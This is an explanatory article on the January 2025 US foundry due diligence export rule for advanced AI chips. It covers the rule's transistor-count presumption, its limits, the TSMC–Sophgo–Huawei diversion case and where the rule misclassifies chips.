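# The January 2025 US foundry due diligence rule

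## Background: chip foundries, export controls and the case behind the rule

The foundry due diligence rule is a US export control regulation for companies that manufacture or package advanced computer chips for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published it on January 16, 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and companies had to comply from January 31. It is an interim final rule, so it took legal effect at once, while BIS was still collecting comments. Manufacturers and packagers must assume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless a party that BIS accepts vouches for it. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips from foreign factories under a false description. BIS narrowed the exceptions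 to this assumption in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the rule remains in force.

### From design file to finished chip

Most companies that design advanced chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The designer sends the foundry a file describing the pattern of every layer of the circuit, and the foundry builds up those layers on a round silicon wafer. The finished wafer carries many copies of the circuit, called dies, from a few dozen for a large AI processor to many hundreds for a small phone chip.

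A die has to be packaged before it can be used. This means cutting the wafer apart, testing the dies, mounting the good ones on a base with electrical connections and sealing the result, called a package. Some foundries do this work themselves. Otherwise the wafers go to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), often one the designer has picked. An AI processor takes its final form only at this stage, when the packager places one or more logic dies (the ones that calculate) beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running.

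A foundry knows a die's manufacturing process, or node, because it runs that process. It also knows the die's area and how many wafers the customer wants. It doesn't necessarily know how fast the circuit will run, how many dies will share a package, what memory will sit next to them or who will buy the product. Dies for phones, network switches and AI processors can come off the same production line.

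### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each item on the EAR's control list has an export control classification number, a short code tied to a technical description. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on this code, the destination, the recipient and the use. Exporters usually determine the code themselves, so a foundry that believes a false performance figure will choose the wrong code and ship the chips without asking BIS for a license.

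The EAR sort destinations into Country Groups. Groups A:1 and A:5 contain close partners of the United States. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. BIS usually names Macau alongside D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries of concern. Taiwan is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so BIS names it separately when it wants to treat Taiwan as a partner.

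The Entity List applies export controls to individual companies. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies to list. The standard, which BIS restates in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of becoming involved. Once a company is listed, suppliers need a license to send it the goods its listing covers.

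The EAR can apply to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea because of the foreign direct product rule. An item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant (or a major component of a plant) that is itself such a product. Foundries everywhere use American equipment and design software, and BIS takes the position that nobody can produce advanced chips without them. The rule has several versions for different items and recipients, and BIS added more in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced computing chips has applied to shipments to any destination since January 2025, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. Not every shipment subject to the EAR needs a license. That depends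 on the item's classification code, destination, recipient and use, so TSMC may need permission from Washington to send a die from Taiwan to a third country.

### What counts as a restricted AI chip

The category at the center of the rule is 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful AI chips. There are two ways into it:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

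BIS introduced these measures in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first is a measure of raw calculating power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the step that neural networks repeat most. The factor of 2 is there because industry data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

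Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area is the area of the logic dies that have non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it.

A chip that performs 60 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 60 × 16 = 1,920, far below 4,800. But if its die area is 300 square millimeters, its performance density is 1,920 ÷ 300 = 6.4, which still puts it in 3A090.a. If the same circuits were spread over 400 square millimeters, the density would drop to 4.8 and the chip would move to a lower category, 3A090.b. The density test exists because a buyer who cannot get large chips could otherwise wire together many small, efficient ones.

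These definitions are difficult for a foundry to apply for two reasons. First, a foundry can easily measure the area of a die, but the MacTOPS figure depends on what the circuits do and how fast they run, and the designer is the natural source for that information. Second, TPP is the total across all the processing units in the finished component. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is below both thresholds, but four of them in one package reach 6,000.

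### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, requiring a license to send chips above a certain performance level to China. A year later, it had learned that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled chips. The October 2023 rule therefore changed the thresholds and extended the license requirement from China to the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS also added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to the Entity List.

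In the same rule, BIS made an earlier attempt to address the foundry problem by adding new red flags. In export law, a red flag is a circumstance that suggests something may be wrong with an order. The exporter must then investigate and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers do not settle the matter, the exporter should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. Red Flag 19 covered any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, and any computer or assembly containing such a chip. A foundry with such an order had to treat the product as highly likely to need a license, whatever the customer claimed about its performance.

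The transistor count was useful because it did not depend on the customer's honesty about speed. But BIS had set the cutoff too high. It later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can reach the 3A090 thresholds, and Red Flag 19 did not help a foundry check the customer's figures for orders below the cutoff. The HBM criterion also had a weakness. The memory joins the logic die only at packaging, so a foundry that delivers bare dies may have to rely on its customer to learn whether there will be any HBM.

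### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors, has been on the Entity List since 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List*. A stricter US ban has cut it off from TSMC since 2020. Its Ascend AI processors were supposed to come from SMIC, China's leading foundry. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and how, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

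On the day it published the foundry rule, BIS also added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Half of them were under the Sophgo or Sophon name. BIS said the companies supported the development of advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". That wording is more cautious than a finding that diversion had taken place. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, including many goods made abroad, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

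The exact number of dies that reached Huawei is uncertain, but it is in the millions. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports the figure with the caution "if true", in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Two million dies would be enough for a million units of the later Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a higher figure of more than 2.9 million. A letter to BIS from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), values the wafers that TSMC made for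 Sophgo at roughly $500 million. If that sum bought the 2.9 million dies, Huawei's side paid about $170 for each.

The TSMC dies mattered because SMIC was struggling. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and they say the stock of TSMC dies sustained production through both years. In an earlier letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC parts in the 910C as well, along with parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

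Officials and lawmakers treat the affair as the reason for the rule. Moolenaar, a Republican, wrote that BIS established it to close the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo had exploited. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and Alper, reporting for Reuters, described it similarly. BIS announced the two measures in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), where Alan Estevez, then its head, spoke of holding foundries accountable for verifying that restricted parties were not getting their chips.

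The chip that Sophgo ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC itself had once made, according to the Reuters reporting in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC therefore had more to go on than Sophgo's description of an unfamiliar design. It also faces a possible US penalty of $1 billion or more for shipments that predate the foundry rule. If such a penalty is justified, existing law already prohibited the trade, and the gap was in detection, because nothing required the foundry to establish what it was making before shipping the dies, as long as the customer's account was plausible.

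### BIS's reasons for a new rule

BIS set out three difficulties when it published the rule. The first is that a company seeking restricted chips for a forbidden buyer can understate the chips' performance, and the foundry has trouble checking. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas confirm this from the industry's side in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. They add that a front company did not have to be Chinese. Before 2025, a company based elsewhere could often buy controlled chips without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week, addressed that gap.

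The second difficulty is that a customer can order a die with a transistor count just under the Red Flag 19 line and then hire an OSAT to package it into a product that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds. The foundry would have supplied the main part of a restricted chip even though it described its own product correctly.

The third applies even when the foundry keeps the wafer through packaging and testing. BIS wrote that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing confidential material such as the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. As BIS presents it, this is the weakest of the three. BIS gives no example of such a contract, and a foundry with TSMC's market position could presumably insist on different terms. The second claim is more persuasive, because the right to read a design file is of limited use if the foundry can't work out the chip's performance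 from it.

BIS therefore based the rule on two facts that a foundry can check, the node and the transistor count, instead of performance figures that it cannot. The foundry already knows the node, and it can establish the transistor count with the packager. Neither fact measures AI performance. A phone processor made on an advanced node may have billions of transistors but be unsuitable for a data center, and BIS acknowledged that its broader license requirement could cover a substantial number of low-risk transactions unless it also provided ways to avoid the requirement.

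## The presumption and whom it binds

BIS wrote the rule's central presumption into the export control list as Note 1 to 3A090.a. The note's opening paragraph contains the presumption, paragraphs a to c list three ways to overcome it, and paragraph d rules out any other way.

### What sets off the presumption

The presumption applies when the shipper is a foundry or an OSAT and the item is an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", which means a logic chip made at the 16/14 nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The shipment can be an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The presumption therefore applies when a foundry in Taiwan sends wafers to a packager in Malaysia or across town, and again when the packager ships the finished chips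 to the designer.

The shipper must presume that the chip falls in 3A090.a and that it is "designed or marketed for datacenters". Without the second presumption, a foundry could accept that a chip was fast and still treat it as a part for gaming computers, which can face looser controls. Under another note to the same category, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside 3A090.a if nobody designed or marketed it for data centers, however high its performance density. More powerful chips that are not meant for data centers may qualify for a license exception, which lets an exporter ship without a license if it meets certain conditions.

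If the presumption stands, the foundry or OSAT must comply with every license requirement that applies to 3A090.a, so it has to handle a phone chip as it would handle an Nvidia data center chip. The presumption is not a ban or a finding that the chip is an AI processor.

At first, chips under the presumption needed a license for every country, as the law firm WSGR told its clients. BIS confirmed in a February 2025 correction that this worldwide requirement applied from January 31, while other 3A090.a chips needed a license only for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Oddly, a foundry could therefore need a license to send an ordinary network chip to a country where a distributor could send an actual AI chip without one. BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement in November 2026, and whether a presumed chip needs a license now depends mainly on where it is going and who owns the recipient.

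The presumption also affects whether US law applies to a chip. BIS added a reminder of the presumption to the version of the foreign direct product rule that covers 3A090 chips. A foundry that must presume a chip falls under 3A090 must therefore also consider that US law may apply to it.

### How much ordinary silicon the node test covers

Node names such as "7 nanometer" are marketing labels that no longer match any measurement on the chip. BIS therefore tied "16/14 nanometer" to a chart in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast. The alternative test, whether a chip uses non-planar transistors, covers processes whose node names would otherwise exclude them. For example, a logic chip made on Intel's 22 nanometer process meets this test because that process had fin-shaped transistors.

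The test covers older technology as well as the latest. The processor in the 2015 iPhone would qualify because it came from 16 and 14 nanometer production lines with non-planar transistors, and so would practically every leading phone processor since then. Most current processors for PCs and servers would also qualify, as would many chips for network switches and driver assistance. Memory is outside the test because it is not logic, though the most capable HBM has its own control category. The simpler chips that manage power or run household appliances are also mostly outside the test because they come from older, planar processes.

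BIS gave no estimate of the number of chips affected, but its first list of approved designers gives some idea of the range. It includes companies that make phone processors (Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek), car chips (Tesla, NXP and Infineon) and network chips (Cisco, Broadcom and Nokia). BIS forecast 375 additional license applications a year. One application can cover many chips, but phone processors alone ship in the hundreds of millions, so the forecast makes sense only if BIS expected that nearly all of this trade could overcome the presumption.

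### Who and what falls outside

The presumption binds only foundries and OSATs. Distributors, server manufacturers and designers selling their own finished chips classify chips by actual performance, and don't have to start by assuming that a chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds. They still can't ship AI chips freely, because a chip that meets those thresholds falls under 3A090.a whoever ships it.

The rule leaves some doubt about which companies count as foundries. The definition in the EAR covers a company that provides "front-end fabrication services", meaning the creation of circuits on a wafer. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS described such companies as manufacturers of chips designed by another party. On that reading, the presumption applies to chips a company makes from its customers' designs but not to chips it makes from its own. The distinction matters little for Intel, which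 makes both, because Intel is also an approved designer and can attest to the performance of its own products.

The preamble says the presumption also does not apply to finished computers and related equipment classified under 4A090, 4A003.z, 4A004.z or 4A005.z, which contain chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds. BIS did not put this exclusion in Note 1, which would have been safer, but the resulting gap is small because this equipment is already controlled for the chips inside it. BIS said that, in practice, the exclusion limits the new requirements mainly to foundries sending chips to designers or OSATs.

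### How a foundry or OSAT overcomes the presumption

A company with an advanced logic chip to ship can work through the note as a series of questions:

1. Is the designer approved or authorized, and has it attested that the chip is outside 3A090.a? An approved designer is on a US government list. An authorized designer is not, but qualifies through the location of its headquarters and its agreement to be the subject of reports to BIS. Either may supply a data sheet or another attestation giving the chip's TPP and performance density. If the figures put the chip outside 3A090.a, the presumption is overcome.

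2. If not, does the foundry package the die itself, outside Macau and the Group D:5 countries? If so, the foundry may attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. A count below 30 billion overcomes the presumption, and BIS set higher limits in later years for packages without HBM.

3. If another company packages the chip, is it an approved OSAT? These companies are on a second government list. An approved OSAT may attest to the transistor count, and the same limits apply.

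4. If the answer is still no, the shipper must treat the chip as a data center chip in 3A090.a. It then needs a license, or a license exception, wherever 3A090.a chips need one.

In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for designers in countries that face a license requirement for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and where the ultimate parent company is headquartered can also matter.

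Paragraph a of the note requires the performance figures as well as approved designer status, although some passages of the preamble give the impression that the status alone is enough. Nvidia is an approved designer, so its data sheets are acceptable as evidence, but this does not help an Nvidia processor whose data sheet shows a TPP above 4,800.

The designer attests to a chip's performance and the packager to its transistor count, so the two attestations help different products. A network switch chip with 60 billion transistors has too many to pass on its count, but it can pass if an approved or authorized designer attests that it is a poor AI processor. A small chip from an unlisted start-up cannot pass on the start-up's data sheet, but it can pass on its count if the right company packages it and BIS has not closed that option to the designer. An unlisted start-up with a large chip cannot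 overcome the presumption, however unsuited the chip is to AI.

The attestation can overcome the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a, but it does not change the chip's classification. BIS considers it very unlikely that a package below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. If such a chip does meet the performance thresholds, it still belongs in 3A090.a.

Under paragraph d, a foundry or OSAT may not rely on the end user or any other party to the transaction to determine a chip's classification, except in the three ways above. It therefore cannot rely on statements from an unlisted designer, a trading company, the final buyer or an OSAT that BIS has not approved. If another company will assemble the package, the attestation of its transistor count must come from an approved OSAT that does the assembly, not from the foundry.

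The Huawei affair shows how the presumption would have worked in practice. In its letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China attributed Huawei's supply to exports of unpackaged advanced dies. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so its performance figures would not have counted. Because neither TSMC nor an approved OSAT packaged the dies, nobody could have attested to their transistor count. TSMC would therefore have had to treat the dies as 3A090.a chips, even if nobody suspected they were going to Huawei.

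### What changes when the burden of proof is reversed

Under the older Red Flag 19, a foundry could start from the customer's own classification of a chip and had to ask questions only if the order met the red flag's criteria. The foundry had to judge whether the customer's account was believable, even though it had a commercial interest in the order. Under the presumption, the foundry starts by assuming that the chip falls in the restricted category, and a lack of evidence counts against the shipment.

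The evidence a foundry needs has also changed. It could previously resolve a red flag with any information that answered the concern, but to overcome the presumption it needs one of the attestations in the note, however confident it is in the customer. Even a foundry that ran the finished chip on a test bench and measured its speed could not rely on that measurement alone. Because the test is mechanical, some harmless chips will stay in the restricted category if a company that doesn't qualify designed or packaged them, and their makers will have to apply for a license or move the packaging to an approved company.

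Enforcement should become easier for the same reason. Previously, if a foundry shipped a chip as unrestricted, BIS had to show that the chip met the 3A090 thresholds or that the foundry had ignored a warning sign. Now BIS can ask for the attestation. If there is none, and a 3A090.a item would have needed a license for that shipment, the foundry has broken the rule regardless of the chip's actual performance.

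The rule also helps foundries. BIS presented it partly as a response to companies that had asked for more detailed guidance on how to check a chip's performance, and promised them "objective, bright-line rules". A valid attestation gives a foundry a much firmer basis for shipping than its own judgment that a customer's explanation sounds right, but BIS still expects the foundry to keep checking the designers it works with.

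The node is easier to verify than the transistor count, which explains much of the note's structure. The node can trigger the presumption because the foundry can establish the node on its own. The transistor count of a finished package depends on how many dies go into it, so BIS accepts the count only from a foundry that does the packaging itself or from an OSAT that the government has vetted.

The designer's attestation fits this logic less well, because it brings back the performance claims that BIS had found hard to check. BIS defends it by arguing that approved designers have passed a government review, and that companies headquartered in Taiwan or in Groups A:1 and A:5 are generally less likely to misstate their specifications. These are plausible reasons to expect fewer false attestations, but they don't give the foundry a way to detect one. The rule still relies on these designers'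 word, and its safeguard is to limit which designers can attest.

### The wording error in paragraph d

Paragraph d also contains a drafting error that reverses its apparent intent. It is supposed to describe the chips that stay under the presumption when no approved designer has attested to their performance. In the preamble, BIS described them as chips for packages with a transistor count "exceeding" the applicable limit or one that no eligible company can confirm. But in the note itself, BIS wrote that the count "is below 30 billion transistors", and it used "below" for the later limits too.

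Taken literally, this makes no sense, because a package with 20 billion transistors would overcome the presumption under paragraph b or c and fall back under it in paragraph d. The sentence is also ungrammatical at this point, which suggests that somebody copied the wording from the earlier paragraphs without adapting it. The preamble leaves little doubt about what BIS meant. The error doesn't exempt large chips from the presumption, because the note's opening paragraph covers every applicable advanced logic chip regardless of its transistor count.

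In a smaller inconsistency, the same passage mentions attestations only from approved designers, although paragraph a also accepts them from authorized designers. The preamble omits authorized designers too, so comparing the two texts, which reveals the "below" error, does not reveal this one. Paragraph a is more specific, and BIS's explanation of how authorized designers overcome the presumption supports following it.

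BIS has left the error in place at least twice. Its February 2025 correction reprinted Note 1 in full with "below" unchanged, and corrected only the table of license requirements above it. In April 2026, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the note again, but changed only the date after which an authorized designer must also have applied for approval, from April 13 to December 31, 2026. The November 2026 rule amended the presumption more substantially, so a company that needs the exact wording of paragraph d should check the EAR as amended by that rule.

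## How transistors are counted and where the limits lie

If BIS does not accept a designer's statement of a chip's performance, only the chip's transistor count can overcome the presumption. The EAR term for this count is "aggregated approximated transistor count", an estimate for the whole package. When BIS added the presumption to the EAR, it also added the formula for this estimate, two ways of applying it and a set of limits.

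### The formula

The calculation starts with a single die:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area in square millimeters

Transistor density is the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" in a square millimeter on the process that made the die. Because density depends on the process, two dies of equal size made on the same process get the same transistor count under the rule, whatever their circuits do.

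The count for the package is the sum over its advanced logic dies:

Aggregated approximated transistor count = count of die 1 + count of die 2 + … + count of die n

Only dies that meet the rule's node test count toward the total. Suppose a package holds a 150 square millimeter die from a process with 91 million transistors per square millimeter, and a 100 square millimeter die from an older process with 29 million. The first contributes 13.65 billion transistors and the second 2.9 billion, for a total of about 16.6 billion. Ordinary memory or a power management die from a planar process would add nothing.

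The stacked memory dies in HBM are not logic, but in the newest generation some manufacturers make the bottom die of the stack on an advanced logic process. A literal reading of the definition would include that die. It adds a modest number of transistors, at most a few billion per stack on the older of these processes, but a package can hold eight stacks.

The formula adds the dies together, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting a design across several dies in the same package.

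### Two ways to count a die

A foundry or OSAT can estimate the transistor count without access to the design by multiplying density by area, though BIS conceded that the result "may be significantly higher than the true transistor count".

Multiplying a process's quoted density by a die's area overstates the transistor count, because the quoted density describes tightly packed circuitry and no real die is tightly packed from edge to edge. Some of the area goes to off-chip connections, analog circuits and gaps that leave room for wiring. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* distinguishes the density of a process from the effective density of a die, which is an average over an actual product. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor made on TSMC's 7 nanometer process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters, or about 66 million per square millimeter. Multiplying that area by the usual estimate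 of 91 million for the process gives 75 billion, almost 40 percent too many.

BIS treats overestimating the transistor count as safe because if an overestimate is below the limit, the true number must be too, and no further check is needed. This holds only if the density figure is a true maximum, and BIS's technical note contains no table of densities. Analysts usually quote a figure based on a mix of standard logic cells, but on-chip memory can be denser. One of AMD's 7 nanometer cache dies has about 4.7 billion transistors on 41 square millimeters, or roughly 115 million per square millimeter. A foundry that used 91 million per square millimeter for a processor consisting largely of such memory could underestimate the count. The words "can be fabricated" suggest using the highest density the process allows, which would avoid this problem but push more ordinary chips over the limit.

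Even for plain logic, published estimates differ, ranging from about 138 million to more than 170 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's 5 nanometer process. A foundry has better data on its own process than outsiders do, but it still has to choose which of its cell designs should represent the process.

The alternative is to count transistors from the layout. The designer sends the foundry a GDS file, which contains the shapes on every layer of the die, and standard verification software can recognize a transistor wherever a gate crosses active silicon. BIS offers this method for "edge cases", meaning chips that exceed the limit under the density method but may actually be below it. An A100 cut down to 400 square millimeters would have 36 billion transistors under the density method but about 26 billion based on its effective density, so the choice of method would determine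 whether it exceeds the limit.

The layout count has to include both "active and passive" transistors. BIS does not define these terms in the note, but passive transistors are presumably those that never switch and serve as capacitors or filler. They can raise the count noticeably. Intel's 2011 Sandy Bridge processor had 995 million transistors in its circuit diagram and 1.16 billion in its layout. A designer's published figure can therefore help estimate the software's count but cannot replace it.

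A foundry already has the GDS file. An OSAT receives finished wafers and ordinarily does not need the file, so it must either use the density method or get help from the foundry. BIS expected the two companies to cooperate. A contract that bars the foundry from analyzing the design file might also prohibit a layout count. But counting shapes reveals far less than determining what a circuit does, and a customer whose chip is just above the limit has a strong reason to consent.

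### The limits

A package overcomes the presumption if a company entitled to attest confirms one of the following:

- its count is below 30 billion;
- it contains no HBM, its count is below 35 billion, and the shipment is completed in 2027; or
- it contains no HBM, its count is below 40 billion, and the shipment is completed in 2029 or later.

The HBM condition applies only to the two higher limits, so a package with HBM and 25 billion transistors passes in any year. It is an easy mistake to summarize the lowest limit as "fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM".

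HBM is a sensible criterion because most large AI processors need it and the packager can see whether it is there. Its absence is some evidence that a large chip has another purpose. The transistor limit presumably rises over time because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation and would otherwise exceed it.

BIS set no higher limit for 2028. The 35 billion figure applies to shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion figure to those completed in 2029 or later. Taken literally, the rule raises the limit for a package without HBM to 35 billion transistors in 2027, returns it to 30 billion in 2028, and raises it to 40 billion in 2029. A foundry could ship a chip with 33 billion transistors in December 2027 but not ship the same chip on the same evidence in January 2028.

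There is no obvious policy reason for this gap. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the next one replaced it. But the same dates appear in the preamble and in each paragraph of the note that mentions the limits, so this gap, unlike the misplaced "below" in paragraph d, can't be corrected by pointing to another part of the document. Unless BIS fixes the wording, it is safest to assume that the limit for 2028 is 30 billion.

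The 35-billion-transistor limit is due to begin on January 1, 2027. BIS did not change the limits when it amended the rule in February 2025 and April 2026, and it mentioned no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 rule. But the November rule did reduce some designers' options, so a foundry planning shipments for 2027 needs to check the amended note for both the current limit and whether a transistor count is still acceptable for that designer.

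The threshold is stricter than that of the older Red Flag 19, which required both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Now 30 billion transistors are enough to keep the presumption in place, with or without HBM, apart from the later concessions.

The chip that TSMC made for Sophgo closely resembled Huawei's original Ascend 910, whose main compute die measured 456 square millimeters. At 91 million transistors per square millimeter, the density method gives about 41 billion transistors. That is under the old cutoff but well over the new limit, so this calculation would not have cleared the chip even if an approved OSAT had packaged it. The correct density estimate may be higher, because Huawei's die was made on a somewhat denser version of the 7 nanometer process, but a layout count could be much lower.

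### What the limits mean in silicon

The table shows how large the advanced logic dies in a package can be before the transistor count given by the density method reaches each limit. The densities are commonly quoted but unofficial estimates for TSMC's processes, and the areas are only as accurate as those estimates.

| TSMC process | Transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
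|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometer | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nanometer | 91 million | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nanometer | 138 million | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |

The machines that print circuits onto wafers can normally expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at a time, which sets the maximum size of an ordinary die. At 16 nanometers, a die that filled the whole field would have a count of about 25 billion transistors, so any package with a single conventional die from this process stays under the 30 billion limit. A die reaches that limit at 38 percent of the field at 7 nanometers, and at 25 percent at 5 nanometers.

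Putting several dies in one package can push the transistor count over the limit. A 200 square millimeter die at 7 nanometers counts as 200 × 91 million = 18.2 billion transistors, which is below the 30 billion limit. Two of these dies in one package total 36.4 billion, which exceeds both that limit and the 35 billion limit for 2027. From 2029 the pair would pass if the package contained no HBM.

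However, the sum includes only the transistors within a single package. If a customer mounted the same two dies in separate packages on one circuit board, each package would pass. The performance density test in 3A090.a guards against this, but the transistor count has no equivalent safeguard.

### Restricted chips that pass

One test of transistor count as a stand-in for performance is the least powerful chip that 3A090.a can cover. That chip has a TPP of 1,600 and must have a performance density of at least 5.92, so its die can be no larger than 270 square millimeters (1,600 ÷ 5.92).

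A 270-square-millimeter die made at 7 nanometers has a transistor count of 24.6 billion, so it can pass even if it meets the definition of a restricted chip. The example is realistic because the A100, made on this process, has a performance density of about 6.0. If performance shrank in proportion to area, an A100 cut down to 270 square millimeters would have a TPP of about 1,630 and remain in 3A090.a.

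At 5 nanometers, the same 270 square millimeters holds 37.3 billion transistors, so the die exceeds the limit. The limit can still miss restricted chips at 5 nanometers, because 270 square millimeters is the largest area at which such a chip is restricted, not its likely area. If a designer achieves a TPP of 1,600 on 200 square millimeters, the performance density rises to 8, which puts the chip further inside 3A090.a, but the transistor count drops to 27.6 billion and the chip passes.

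Much more powerful chips can also pass. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimeters and is made on a process in the 5 nanometer family. A die just under the 217 square millimeter limit with the same performance per square millimeter would have a TPP of about 4,200. That is over a quarter of the H100's TPP and more than two and a half times the lower threshold of 3A090.a.

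Layout counts leave even more room for powerful chips to pass, as Google's TPU v4 shows. Google used this 7 nanometer chip to train large AI models, and reports that it has 22 billion transistors, a die of less than 600 square millimeters and a speed of 275 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 275 × 16 = 4,400 and its performance density at least 7.3, which puts it well within 3A090.a. With a die close to 600 square millimeters, it would have about 54 billion transistors by the density method and fail. On a layout count it would probably pass, even if the software found a few billion more transistors than Google reports. The condition on HBM wouldn't affect it, because that applies only to chips with at least 30 billion transistors.

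Google is an approved designer and does not need to rely on the transistor count. But an unlisted company with a similar design could have relied on it for as long as that route was open to its chips. The example is awkward for BIS because this chip falls within the limit under the more accurate of its two counting methods. It exceeds the limit only under the density method, which overstates the number of transistors it has.

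All these chips remain in 3A090.a regardless of their transistor count, so a foundry that knows their true performance can't use the count as an excuse. The risk comes from chips whose designer has hidden their true performance from the foundry.

### Harmless chips that fail

The opposite error, where a chip exceeds the transistor limit but falls well below the performance thresholds, is easier to find in consumer products. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion transistors, nearly twice the limit. Its graphics unit performs about 10.4 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which is a TPP of roughly 330. Adding its small AI accelerator brings the total to around 500, less than a third of the lowest TPP that can put a chip in 3A090.a.

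Server processors have the same problem, and adding their dies together makes it worse. The largest of AMD's Epyc processors from 2022 contain twelve 5 nanometer compute dies with about 6.5 billion transistors each. Any one of these dies would be far below the limit, but together they have close to 80 billion transistors, not counting the die that connects them.

Transistor count is a poor guide to TPP because processors use transistors for much besides the multiply-accumulate operations that determine it, including large caches, general-purpose cores, video circuits and network connections. An AI processor devotes much more of its silicon to arithmetic, so the TPU v4 has over eight times the TPP of an M1 Max with fewer than half as many transistors.

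Apple and AMD can attest to performance instead, so the error affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Some may design a smaller chip to avoid needing a license.

### What changes as chips become denser

As density rises, a growing number of ordinary chips approach the limit. The 3 nanometer generation is estimated to fit about 200 million transistors per square millimeter, so a package with 150 square millimeters of logic reaches 30 billion. Phone processors are already close. MediaTek's Dimensity 9400, from 2024, has 29.1 billion transistors. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nanometer phone chip from 2025, has 19 billion and would still pass on its count. That mattered because Xiaomi is a Chinese company and can't attest to the chip's performance itself. The November 2026 rule may have made the count irrelevant for designers like Xiaomi, but chips from comparable companies elsewhere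 will reach the limit within a generation or two.

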